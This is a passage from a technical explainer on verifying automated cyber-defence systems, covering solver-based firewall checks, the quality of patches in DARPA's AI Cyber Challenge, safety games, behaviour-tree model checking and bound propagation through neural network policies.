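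DARPA says the attackers were mathematically guaranteed to stay in their partition, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded radio jamming and attacks requiring physical access to the quadcopter. Within those limits, the red team reported no isolation failures in the verified components it assessed, and in its final report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

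### Bad decisions by an uncompromised defender

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it, because designers should not limit in advance what a military user can do. Their requirements therefore cover whether a command is genuine and well formed, while the sender judges whether it is sensible. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) criticises HACMS on this point because the programme did not consider how seemingly harmless commands could make an aircraft fail.

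In a company network, the automated defender is an authorised user. A firewall that accepts commands only from the defender will still carry out its command to block the company's own payroll server. The defender might send that command even if its software is intact, because of a false alert or one forged by an attacker. A forged alert would arrive through a channel that the access policy permits, like the false report from the captured reader. A proof about the platform rules out one way for an attacker to misuse the defender, but it does not change *q*, the probability that an alert is true.

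The *geofence* in the third phase of HACMS dealt with behaviour more directly. It overrides the other software when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area, whether because of malware or an ordinary bug. The nearest equivalent for a defender that edits firewall rules is a check on each edit before it takes effect.

### Checking a firewall change with a solver

ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has called for research into how to prove that actions considered low-risk really are. Part of the answer already exists for firewall changes.

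A simple firewall allows or drops a packet according to a few fields in its header, mainly the source and destination addresses, the protocol and the port numbers. Each field is a string of bits, so a rule's condition is a statement about bits. For example, the condition "the destination is in 10.0.2.0/24" fixes the first 24 bits of the destination address and leaves the last eight free, so it covers the 256 addresses from 10.0.2.0 to 10.0.2.255.

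Many firewalls go down a list of rules and apply the first one that matches. Suppose the list is "deny packets that meet condition *m*₁, allow packets that meet *m*₂, deny everything else". It allows a packet *p* exactly when

¬*m*₁(*p*) ∧ *m*₂(*p*),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A longer list gives a longer formula of the same kind.

Forwarding rules also become formulas. A router normally uses the rule that matches the most leading bits of the destination address, so it sends a packet to a given neighbour when the address matches a rule for that neighbour and no more specific rule that leads elsewhere. A packet gets through a path if every router on the path forwards it to the next and every firewall allows it, so the formula for the path joins these conditions with "and".

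Let *A*(*p*) mean that the network allows packet *p* before the change, let *A*′(*p*) mean that it allows *p* afterwards, and let *R*(*p*) mean that the operator has listed *p* as required. The check asks whether any packet satisfies

*R*(*p*) ∧ *A*(*p*) ∧ ¬*A*′(*p*).

A change breaks a listed requirement that the network was meeting only if it stops a packet that is required to get through and did get through before the change.

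A program called a solver can answer this question without trying every packet. Two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol number take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Testing a billion per second would take over 600 trillion years. Solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once, and they have improved quickly. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment that ran old and new solvers on the same computer and problems. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds. Some formulas are still too hard for them, because no known method is fast in every case.

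In an invented example, a firewall allows web traffic (port 443) and remote logins (port 22) to every address in 10.0.2.0/24. The operator's one listed requirement is that staff machines in 10.0.1.0/24 can reach the payroll service at 10.0.2.15 on port 443. The defender classifies 10.0.2.77 as infected and proposes to block port 443 for all of 10.0.2.0/24.

The solver returns a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.0.1.8 to 10.0.2.15 on port 443. The packet is required, the old rules allow it and the new rule drops it. The operator or the defender can use it to identify which service the change would cut off.

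The defender then proposes to block port 443 only for 10.0.2.77. A packet would now break the requirement only if its destination were both 10.0.2.15, which the requirement covers, and 10.0.2.77, which the new rule blocks. The last eight bits of these addresses are 00001111 and 01001101, so the second of the eight would have to be both 0 and 1. No such packet exists, so the change passes.

A block can pass this check even when a needed service is unreachable. If 10.0.2.77 also runs the warehouse's label printers and nobody has listed them, the narrow block will stop the printers and still pass. If an earlier rule had already blocked the payroll service, even the broad block would pass, because it would not make the service any less reachable. A separate query, *R*(*p*) ∧ ¬*A*(*p*), finds services that are already unreachable.

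The check also does not establish that the block will contain the infection. To test that, the operator can ask the solver for any packet to 10.0.2.77 that the new rules allow. It would return one on port 22, because the defender blocked only web traffic, so an intruder could still log in remotely. In the rule for acting without approval, the check on required services bears on *C*, the harm done by a needless action, and the check on containment bears on *D*, the damage the action prevents. Neither check establishes whether 10.0.2.77 is infected.

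Some requirements also need more than one packet to express. For example, a formula that keeps at least one of two login servers reachable has to consider both together, because blocking one is acceptable but blocking both is not. Two copies of a defender running this check at the same time would still need something like the token from the earlier example.

### Checking whole networks

Researchers have applied the same approach to networks with many devices. In *Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) treat a packet header as a plain string of bits and each device as a function that changes, forwards or drops sets of such strings. Their tool starts with a set of packets at one point in the network, applies each device's function in turn and tracks which packets arrive where. On Stanford University's backbone network, it found all the forwarding loops, in which packets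 circle without arriving, in less than ten minutes. It took 13 seconds to check whether one part of the network could reach another.

Header space analysis examines the current forwarding rules, but routers recalculate many of those rules when a connection fails or a defender disconnects a device. A change that looks harmless under the current rules could therefore cut off a service once the routers have adjusted. Minesweeper, a tool that Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017) present in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, addresses this by translating the routing protocols themselves into formulas. A solver then searches for any stable state, meaning a set of routes on which the routers could settle, that breaks a requirement. The researchers checked four properties on 152 real networks belonging to a large cloud provider and found 120 violations. On artificial networks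 with hundreds of routers, Minesweeper could verify complex properties in under five minutes, which is fast enough for planned maintenance but too slow for a response needed within seconds.

Cloud providers also use such tools in daily operation. *Validating Datacenters at Scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft has used a solver-based tool called SecGuru since 2013 to check access rules in its Azure cloud. A companion tool checks forwarding tables by splitting a requirement on the whole data centre into small checks on individual devices, which can run in parallel. Microsoft runs some of these checks before a change takes effect, which is when an automated defender would need them.

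These tools establish which machines can communicate, but Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) point out in *Shielded Analysis* that the tools do not model a strategic attacker. In the example above, the solver can show that port 22 is still open, but it does not determine what an intruder would do next or how the defender should respond.

### Patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

Patches are harder to check than firewall rules, because a program does much more with its input than allow or drop it. The largest test of automated patching so far is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams looked for flaws in open-source programs and wrote patches for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

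*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the competition's records. The scored programs contained 63 planted flaws, most modelled on real ones. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had together found 54 of these and patched 43, and the flaw-by-flaw results in *SoK* imply the same number of patches. The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in real projects and patched 12.

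The teams' scores are a weaker measure of how well the systems could repair software. The winner scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability. Some systems stopped contributing partway through, possibly because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space.

Every system checked a patch by building the program and running the input that had triggered the flaw, and all but one also ran the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues tested the reliability of these checks by giving the 63 flaws to two general tools: MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. MultiRetrieval produced patches that passed every automatic check for 57 flaws, but expert reviewers found that 26 of these patches were wrong. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, of which 20 were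 wrong.

Some of the wrong patches hid a symptom, for example by limiting how many times a loop could run without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Others blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced incorrect colours along edges, an error that no test covered. Another removed an instruction that released memory, so the program used more and more memory as it ran.

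The two highest-scoring teams did better, with 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong. These rates are not directly comparable with those of the general tools, which worked under laboratory conditions and received the triggering inputs in advance. A third team had no wrong patches, but Zhang and colleagues think this partly reflects strict filtering and which flaws it patched. Even at the top two teams' rates, an operator who installed every patch the system marked as ready should expect roughly one in five or six to be defective.

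There is less evidence from outside the competition. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems remain largely unusable by anyone but their original teams, because they depend on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. They adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. This shows that the system can find flaws, but not how good its patches would be.

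### Tests and proofs for a patch

A small invented program shows how testing a patch differs from proving something about it. The program copies a message into a 64-byte space without checking the message's length, so a longer message overwrites neighbouring memory. One patch rejects messages of more than 64 bytes. Another makes the common mistake of rejecting messages of 64 bytes or more. A third deletes the copying step.

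The developers test the program with an ordinary 10-byte message and a 200-byte attack. They could also try to prove that the program never writes outside the space, or that it handles every message of up to 64 bytes as it did before.

| Patch | Two tests | Proof of no overflow | Proof of unchanged behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject more than 64 bytes | Pass | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reject 64 bytes or more | Pass | Succeeds | Fails at 64 bytes |
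| Delete the copying step | Fail at 10 bytes | Succeeds | Fails at 10 bytes, among others |

The tests miss the second patch's mistake because neither message is exactly 64 bytes long. The proof of no overflow covers messages of every length, but it also succeeds for the patch that makes the program useless. Only the proof of unchanged behaviour separates the correct patch from the other two. It checks whether any input that should work, and worked before, would now fail, which is almost the same as the firewall check.

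Even this proof does not establish what the program should do with a message of more than 64 bytes. The old behaviour was the flaw, so it cannot serve as the standard for the new behaviour. Somebody has to decide whether the program should reject or shorten the message, and write that decision into the specification.

Proofs about individual classes of error are already practical for large programs. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, a Facebook tool that looks for null-pointer errors and resource leaks, and takes less than ten minutes to check a change to a code base of millions of lines. Such a tool might have caught the patch that stopped releasing memory. It would not have caught the patch that produced incorrect colours, because the patched program used memory properly.

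Proofs of intended behaviour are much rarer because they need a full specification, which most existing software lacks. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because the verifiers have to work out the requirements from the code and its documentation. But *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a teaching kernel that its designers had not written with verification in mind. The researchers completed the proof in 102 days with the help of AI agents. They fixed several bugs in the kernel, and the proof covers the corrected version.

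This comes close to verified repair, although the researchers warn that they proved one precise theorem and did not show that xv6 is free of bugs. The kernel also has only 6,657 lines of code, while Wireshark, one of the programs in the AI Cyber Challenge, has 4.9 million. Proving that a patch preserved Wireshark's intended behaviour would first require a precise statement of that behaviour.

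## Model checking a defence against an attacker

*Model checking* is an automatic search through all the behaviours of a model. Unlike the firewall checks, it can follow an exchange of moves of any length between an intruder and a defender.

### States, transitions and "always"

A *state* is a complete description of the model at one moment, and a *transition* is a step from one state to another. The two login servers from the earlier example make a small model. Each server's copy of the defender is idle, is about to isolate its server after finding the other one online, or has already isolated it. Two copies with three possible conditions each give nine states.

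The requirement was that the defender never isolates both servers. In temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, it becomes

□¬(*a* ∧ *b*),

where □ means "always", *a* means that server A is isolated and *b* means the same of server B. The formula holds if ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) is true in every state of every run that the model allows. To find out, a model checker starts where both copies are idle, follows every transition and keeps a list of the states it reaches. Without the token, it reaches all nine states, including the forbidden one, and the path it took there is the counterexample. With the token, it reaches only five, and the forbidden state is not among them. No run can ever leave those five states, so the search has settled the question for runs of any length.

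*Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) uses this notation for network requirements such as "Service A will always be enabled on host 1". This is a safety property, so any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "It is always the case that service A will eventually be enabled" is a weaker requirement and not a safety property. It allows outages as long as each one ends, so no finite record of an outage can refute it. The games described below deal only with safety properties.

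### Safety games

Security researchers have used model checkers for years to draw *attack graphs*, which show the sequences of exploits that would let an attacker break a requirement. Fu and colleagues object that these graphs leave out anything the defender might do during the attack. A network that looks impossible to defend on an attack graph may be defensible if the defender can disconnect a machine partway through.

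In a *safety game*, the defender and attacker take turns moving, and the defender loses if play ever reaches an unsafe position. The aim is to find out whether the defender can avoid every unsafe position, whatever the attacker does. Here is an invented game with six positions.

| Position | To move | Situation | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker | Attacker controls a laptop | Infect the file server → 2 |
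| 2 | Defender | Attacker also controls the file server | Rebuild the server → 1; scan it → 3 |
| 3 | Attacker | The scan is running | Wait → 2; copy the database password → 4 |
| 4 | Defender | Attacker has the password | Rebuild the server → 5; scan it → 5 |
| 5 | Attacker | Attacker still has the password | Wait → 4; log in to the database → 6 |
| 6 | – | Attacker has the database (unsafe) | Game over |

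The standard algorithm works backwards from the unsafe positions and collects every position from which the attacker can force a loss:

1. Start with a set that contains every unsafe position.
2. Add each attacker position that has at least one move into the set.
3. Add each defender position whose every move leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, each time using the set as it stood at the end of the previous round, until a round adds nothing.

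The finished set is the *attractor*, and the positions outside it form the defender's *winning region*. The two rules differ because the attacker needs only one move that leads into the set, while the defender loses only if every move leads there.

In the example, the set starts as {6}. The first round adds position 5, because the attacker can log in from there. The second adds position 4, because neither of the defender's moves there cancels the stolen password, so both lead to 5. The third adds position 3, because the attacker can copy the password. The fourth round adds nothing, because the defender can move from position 2 to 1 by rebuilding the server, and the only move from position 1 leads to 2. The winning region is therefore the remaining positions, {1, 2}. A defender that starts at position 1 can keep the database safe for ever by always rebuilding the server instead of scanning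 it.

At position 3 nothing irreversible has happened, and the defender gets another chance if the attacker waits. The position is in the attractor because the defender can't count on the attacker waiting. If the defender could cancel the password at position 4 and return to position 1, position 4 would have a safe move, and so only positions 5 and 6 would be lost. Scanning the server would then be safe too.

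The winning defence keeps the database safe, but the attacker can infect the file server again after every rebuild, so staff may hardly ever have a working file server.

In a finite safety game, one side can force a win from any position. If the starting position is in the attractor, the algorithm has therefore proved that no defence exists in the model. Testing or training cannot prove this, because a better defence might still be found.

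### A network of five hosts

Hsain and Almuhammadi solved a game of this kind for a network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each host has one of five statuses: clean, compromised, detected, isolated or destroyed. The attacker starts in control of the gateway. On each turn it can spread along a link to a clean host, destroy a host it controls, or do nothing. The defender can monitor a host, which turns a hidden compromise into a detected one. It can also isolate a host, restore an isolated host to clean status, repair a destroyed host, or do nothing. A direct link from the gateway to the workstation represents a forgotten VPN (remote-access) configuration that bypasses the web server.

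The game has two specifications. The defender's has two clauses:

- The database and the backup server must never both be compromised, detected or destroyed at the same time.
- At least three hosts must always be running, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed.

The attacker's specification allows it at most two attempts to destroy a host. The game enforces this limit by removing any further attempts from the attacker's available moves. If breaking the limit were treated as another unsafe condition instead, the attacker could win by breaking it.

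Five hosts with five possible statuses each give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. A position also records whose turn it is (two possibilities), the status of the defender's requirements (six) and the number of destruction attempts the attacker has made (four). This gives 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 are unsafe from the outset. The algorithm marked another 26,270 as unsafe in four rounds, leaving a winning region of 23,730. The starting position is in this region, so Hsain and Almuhammadi certify the network as *defensible*. The size of the region does not measure the probability of a successful defence, because it includes many positions that would never arise in play.

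They then changed the network or one of the specifications in four ways. To see how well the certified defences would work in practice, they trained an attacking program and a defending program against each other, and allowed the defender only moves that stay in the winning region. New intrusions began from time to time after the defender had cleaned every host. The last column of the table gives the average share of clean hosts late in training, over ten runs.

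| Configuration | Winning region | Defender's actions that are safe, on average | Clean hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| All hosts linked, backup reachable only from the database | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destroying hosts | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| Only two hosts have to keep running | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

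All five configurations are defensible. The winning regions of the fully linked network and the network without the bypass differ by only 548 positions, yet the defender kept 22.7 per cent of hosts clean in the first and 80.7 per cent in the second. Links determine how fast the attacker can spread, but the defender can isolate or repair a host whatever it is linked to. With extra links, the defender therefore still has a safe response to each attack but has much more work to do. An operator who looked only at the certificates would think the two networks equally good.

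The columns can also rank configurations in opposite orders. Letting the attacker destroy any number of hosts shrinks the winning region the most, but the defender still kept more than twice as many hosts clean as in the fully linked network. The attacker can destroy only hosts it already controls, so destroying one never reduces the number of clean hosts. The winning region is largest when only two hosts have to keep running, but the defender then has less to achieve, so the larger region isn't evidence of a better network.

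### A defence that works in all five configurations

The five positive verdicts are less informative than they look, because the rules allow one simple defence that always succeeds. The defender isolates the backup server on its first turn, leaves it isolated, and from then on repairs any host the attacker destroys.

The attacker moves first but can't take both the database and the backup server in one move from the gateway. Once the backup server is isolated, the attacker can't reach it, so the clause about the pair can't fail. Four hosts are still running. The attacker can destroy one of them per turn and the defender repairs it on the next, so the number running never falls below three. This argument doesn't depend on how the hosts are linked or how often the attacker may destroy one. It also explains why Hsain and Almuhammadi found all 90 of their randomly generated networks defensible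 under the original specifications.

A company that followed this defence would have no working backups. The specification permits it because neither clause requires the backup server to be connected. The trained defenders had a reason to avoid it, since their score counted clean hosts and an isolated host is not clean, but the verdict depends only on the specification. A third clause limiting how long the backup server may stay isolated would make the certificate more useful, and some of the configurations might then fail.

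### What the certificate assumes

Hsain and Almuhammadi restrict their method to games in which both players see the whole state, each move has only one possible result, and the players take turns. The certificate also applies only if the attacker behaves as specified.

Full observation is hard to reconcile with the five statuses, which define a compromised host as one that the attacker can access without the defender knowing. A defender that sees the whole state knows about every compromise. In a short sample play from the paper, the attacker spreads to the database, and the defender isolates the database on its next turn without having monitored it. A defender unaware of the compromise would have had no particular reason to choose that host.

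The difference can decide whether a move is safe. In the fully linked network, if the attacker controls only the gateway and it is the defender's turn, doing nothing is safe because the defender can still isolate the backup server a turn later. If the attacker also controls the database and the defender has not detected this, doing nothing loses, because the attacker will spread from the database to the backup server. A defender with ordinary sensors would see the same thing in both positions and could not tell which list of safe moves applied.

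The verdict of "defensible" still holds despite this objection, because the simple defence above requires the defender to notice only that a host has gone offline. But the clean-host figures may be too high, because the learning programs saw the true status of every host. A defender with ordinary sensors would probably have kept fewer hosts clean.

The model also assumes that a repair takes one turn and always works, whereas rebuilding a real server may take hours and may fail. If the attacker could make two moves for each of the defender's, it could destroy two hosts before the first repair. With the backup server isolated, only two hosts would then be running, and the simple defence would break its second clause. Fu and colleagues make the same assumption about turns in their games, and justify it by treating the defence as a reaction to each exploit.

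Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker never shrinks the defender's winning region. A certificate may therefore fail against an attacker with more options, such as one who finds a link missing from the model. The analysis covers the VPN bypass, for example, only because somebody remembered to include it.

The game also starts with a real intruder on the gateway and has no false alerts, so it can't help estimate *q*, the probability that an alert is true. It is relevant, however, to the other two quantities in the rule for acting without approval. The clause about running hosts limits *C*, the harm done by a needless action, because a defender that keeps to safe moves always leaves at least three machines running. The clause about the database and the backup server is relevant to *D*, because it identifies a loss that the defender's actions can prevent.

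### How fast the number of positions grows

Each additional host multiplies the number of positions by five. If the two specifications stayed the same, the totals would be as follows.

| Hosts | Positions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 150,000 |
| 6 | 750,000 |
| 10 | 469 million |
| 13 | 59 billion |
| 20 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ |

This growth is called *state explosion*. The algorithm is efficient, since its running time is proportional to the number of positions and moves, and a laptop solved the five-host game almost instantly. But with 20 hosts, which is fewer than many small offices have, storing one bit for each position would take about 570 terabytes.

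One remedy is to handle positions in groups. The condition "the database is isolated" describes 625 of the 3,125 combinations of host statuses without listing any of them. A *binary decision diagram* stores a set of positions as a compact network of yes-or-no questions about such conditions, and a program can run each round of the algorithm on the diagrams. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool that solves safety games this way. It reports that the tool is much faster than listing positions one by one, and applies it to a case with one attacker and several defenders. How much this helps depends on how regular the sets are, and some sets have no compact diagram.

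Another remedy is *abstraction*, which leaves detail out of the model. Suppose a company has 20 workstations and four servers. If the engineers treat the workstations as a single host, the game shrinks from about 3 × 10¹⁸ positions to 150,000. That host has only one "isolate" move, and the engineers have to decide what it stands for. If it means disconnecting all 20 workstations at once, the proof is sound, but one infected laptop would leave 20 people unable to use their workstations. If it means disconnecting one workstation, the model overstates what the defender can do. Removing an intruder from three workstations would take three turns, but the model counts only one, so the analysis could certify a network that cannot be defended.

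Model checking takes even more computation when the defender can't observe the full state of the network. A defender that can't tell a compromised host from a clean one has to keep track of every situation that fits what it has seen. If all five hosts look clean, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. The defender's knowledge is some non-empty set of these, and there are 2³² − 1 such sets, or about 4.3 billion. Many of them may never arise, but the number can grow exponentially with the size of the original game. When several defenders each see a different part of the network and have to act as a team, no algorithm can solve every case. In Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli's tool, each player chooses its moves based on the full history of states, so every defender observes the full state.

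Researchers who model realistically what a defender can see often give up formal guarantees. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) models the defender's uncertainty in CAGE-2, a simulated network of 13 hosts that many groups use to compare automated defenders. There are too many states to assign a probability to each one, so the method uses a particle filter, which tracks a sample of possible states, and trains a policy on the result. Such a policy may do well on average, but the training does not prove that it avoids every unsafe state.

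Uncertainty can also help the defender. In Fu and colleagues' games, the defender has planted decoys and the attacker does not know which machines are decoys. The defender can then meet some requirements with certainty against any attacker who plays rationally given that mistaken picture. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who learns where the decoys are.

### Checking a particular defender

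A winning region shows that a good defence exists, but an operator who has already bought an automated defender needs to know whether that product follows such a defence. Because the product's choices are fixed, the model checker only has to try everything that the attacker and the rest of the network might do. Engineers still have to describe the defender in a form that the model checker can use, such as a *behaviour tree*.

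A behaviour tree is a diagram of conditions and actions that people can read. The program runs through it from the top at regular intervals, called *ticks*. The nodes at the ends of the branches either check a condition or perform an action, and each reports success, failure or "still running". Two other kinds of node control the order by running their children from left to right. A *sequence* stops at the first child that does not succeed, and a *selector* stops at the first that does not fail.

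An invented defender for ransomware alerts could have a selector at the top with two children:

- a sequence: "Is this a ransomware alert?", "Is the host something other than a login server?", "Isolate the host";
- a single action: "Notify the analyst".

The requirement "the defender never isolates a login server" holds, because the sequence stops before the isolation whenever the host is a login server. The requirement "the analyst hears about every ransomware alert" fails. A ransomware alert on a laptop is a counterexample, because the isolation succeeds and the selector stops before it reaches the notification. A reader could find this mistake in a tree with six nodes but might easily miss it in one with several hundred.

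Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for such checks in *BehaVerify*. The user writes the tree, its surroundings and the requirements in one file. BehaVerify translates the file for an existing model checker, nuXmv, which either confirms each requirement or returns a counterexample. Requirements can cover what will happen or what could happen. In one example, a drone flies in a random direction at each tick. It always remains able to reach its goal, but it is false that it will always eventually do so, because it might fly back and forth between north and south for ever. Similarly, for an automated defender, "the server can always be restored" would be a weaker guarantee than "the server is always eventually restored".

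BehaVerify avoids one source of state explosion by treating a whole tick as a single transition. A more obvious translation uses one transition per node and has to record how far the program has got through the tree. For a test tree with 263 nodes, the obvious translation gives about 2²²⁷ possible states and BehaVerify's gives about a thousand. Checking one requirement took 53 seconds with the obvious translation and 0.11 seconds with BehaVerify's. BehaVerify also checked a tree of 2,055 nodes, in about two seconds for one type of requirement and two and a half minutes for another. With its translation, the number of states depends on the variables that the tree reads and writes, so a defender that tracked the status of every host in a large network would still face the growth in states described above.

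The tool also found a flaw in a drone controller that another research group had published. The drone was supposed to land when its battery became critical, but if it was mid-manoeuvre, the tree resumed the manoeuvre at the next tick and skipped the battery check. That group had missed the flaw because its specification did not mention the battery. A defender that resumed a long scan at every tick could miss a more urgent alert in the same way.

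In their paper, Serbinowska and colleagues check behaviour trees that control drones, a Mars rover or a train, as well as artificial trees for measuring speed. They also report running trees with verified requirements on several robots, including underwater vehicles and quadcopter drones. None of the trees they check is for cyber defence. They mention cyber defence only in their introduction, where they cite two works that use behaviour trees for it.

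One of these, *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024), uses a tree with five actions. One picks a strategy to suit the attacker's behaviour, another decides what kind of operation to carry out, and the other three deploy decoys, analyse hosts, or remove the attacker and restore machines. Neural networks make the most important choices. In CAGE-2, against an attacker that changed its strategy partway through, the tree's total penalty was 39 per cent lower than that of a leading method that settled on one strategy at the start. This result comes from simulation, and Potteiger and colleagues did not prove anything about the tree. The other work, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024), adds a monitor that checks for departures from expected behaviour while the defender runs.

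BehaVerify can handle trees that contain neural networks, but the method used in its experiments would not work for the cyber-defence tree. That method runs the network on every possible input and stores the outputs in a table. The drone's network had 10,000 possible inputs. The networks in the cyber-defence tree take 52 bits describing 13 hosts as input, so a table would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ rows.

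Engineers could still check the readable part of the tree by allowing the networks to make any choice in the model. They might prove, for example, that the tree never restores a host unless the network in charge has selected that kind of operation. Because the proof would hold for any network, however badly trained, it would not show that the network chooses well.

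## Verifying defenders that learned their behaviour

To find out whether neural networks such as those in Potteiger and colleagues' behaviour tree choose well, engineers have to analyse the networks themselves.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer scores every available action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. An engineer can look up any weight, but no weight corresponds to a condition such as "the host is a login server". One policy described below has four layers of 512 neurons, with 786,432 weights between those layers alone, and a single choice may depend on any of them. Running the network in one situation doesn't show what it would do in a slightly different one.

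### What verification can establish about a policy

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, classify methods for checking policies that a computer learned by trial and reward. They distinguish them in three ways:

- *Formal or probabilistic.* A formal method covers every input in a stated range. A probabilistic method estimates how likely a violation is, or gives a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.
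- *One step or many.* A one-step method examines a single decision, such as whether the policy would isolate the payroll server in any of a set of situations. A multi-step method examines where a series of decisions can lead.
- *Strength of the guarantee.* A *sound* method never reports a false property as proved. A *complete* method always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A method that is sound but incomplete sometimes answers "unknown".

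Tools that check one step at a time are the most mature, but Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass a check at every step and still fail over a long run. For example, a defender might repeatedly delay isolating a machine by a minute, staying within its limits each time, until the intruder has moved to another machine.

Some methods also map the inputs on which a policy fails. Such a map could help an operator by showing, for example, that a defender misbehaves only when one sensor is offline. Exact maps are slow to compute. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

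### Passing bounds through a network

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to isolate a login server. Its only input, *x*, measures how far the server's traffic is above or below its usual level, on a scale where ordinary days fall between −1 and 1. It has two neurons before the final scores:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*).

The score for isolating the server is *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the score for leaving it alone is always 1.5. The operator wants a proof that the network never isolates the server on an ordinary day. This is true because *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the absolute value of *x*, which is at most 1 on such a day. In a real network nobody could see this at a glance, so a verifier has to calculate it.

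The simplest method passes a range through each layer in turn. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. The score for leaving the server alone is 1.5, which lies inside that range, so the method can't rule out an isolation. If the score had been 2.5, the proof would be complete.

The bound of 2 is too loose. To reach it, both neurons would have to equal 1 together, which would require traffic to be far above and far below its usual level at the same time. The method allows this because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores that both depend on *x*. In a network with many layers, each layer can loosen the bound further.

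One remedy is to split the input range. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. The sum therefore stays below 1.5 over the whole range, which proves the property.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves a bound of exactly 1, without splitting.

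Current tools combine the two remedies. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), calculates linear bounds and splits the problem where they are too loose. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every neuron whose total could be positive or negative. A standard test network for aircraft collision avoidance has 300 neurons, which could mean 2³⁰⁰ pieces. *FAME* (2026), which also uses linear bounds, notes that exact methods quickly become intractable for realistic networks.

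Bounding the outputs of Potteiger and colleagues' networks would avoid the impossibly large table that BehaVerify would need, because one calculation covers a whole range of inputs. But the bounds might be too loose over so wide a range to prove anything useful.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show that earlier robustness certifiers sometimes certified results they should not have, which attackers could exploit. They wrote a replacement and proved its code correct. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong verdict and award 10 for a right one, and some of their test problems have answers known in advance. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a running network rounds its results.

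### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

To find out how a whole incident might end, engineers need a model of what follows each action. A *Markov decision process* lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. The probability that an attacker reaches a server also depends on which actions the defender takes, so the process alone does not determine it. Once a fixed policy supplies those actions, only the probabilities of moving between states remain, and the model becomes a *Markov chain*.

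In an invented example, an attacker controls a workstation, and at each step the defender can either restore or scan it. The probabilities are as follows.

| Action | Workstation restored | Attacker reaches critical server | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Scan | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose the policy always restores, and let *p* be the probability that the attacker eventually reaches the server. The attacker gets there on the first step with probability 0.2. With probability 0.3 nothing changes, and the chance of reaching the server is *p* again. So

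*p* = 0.2 + 0.3*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A policy that always scans would lose the server with certainty. Without a policy, the model can therefore establish only that the answer lies somewhere between 0.29 and 1.

The same model gives an estimate of *D*, the damage that acting now prevents. If the defender scans once while waiting for approval and then restores, the probability of losing the server is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.57, which is double the risk of restoring immediately. If losing the server would cost 1,000,000, *D* is about 286,000.

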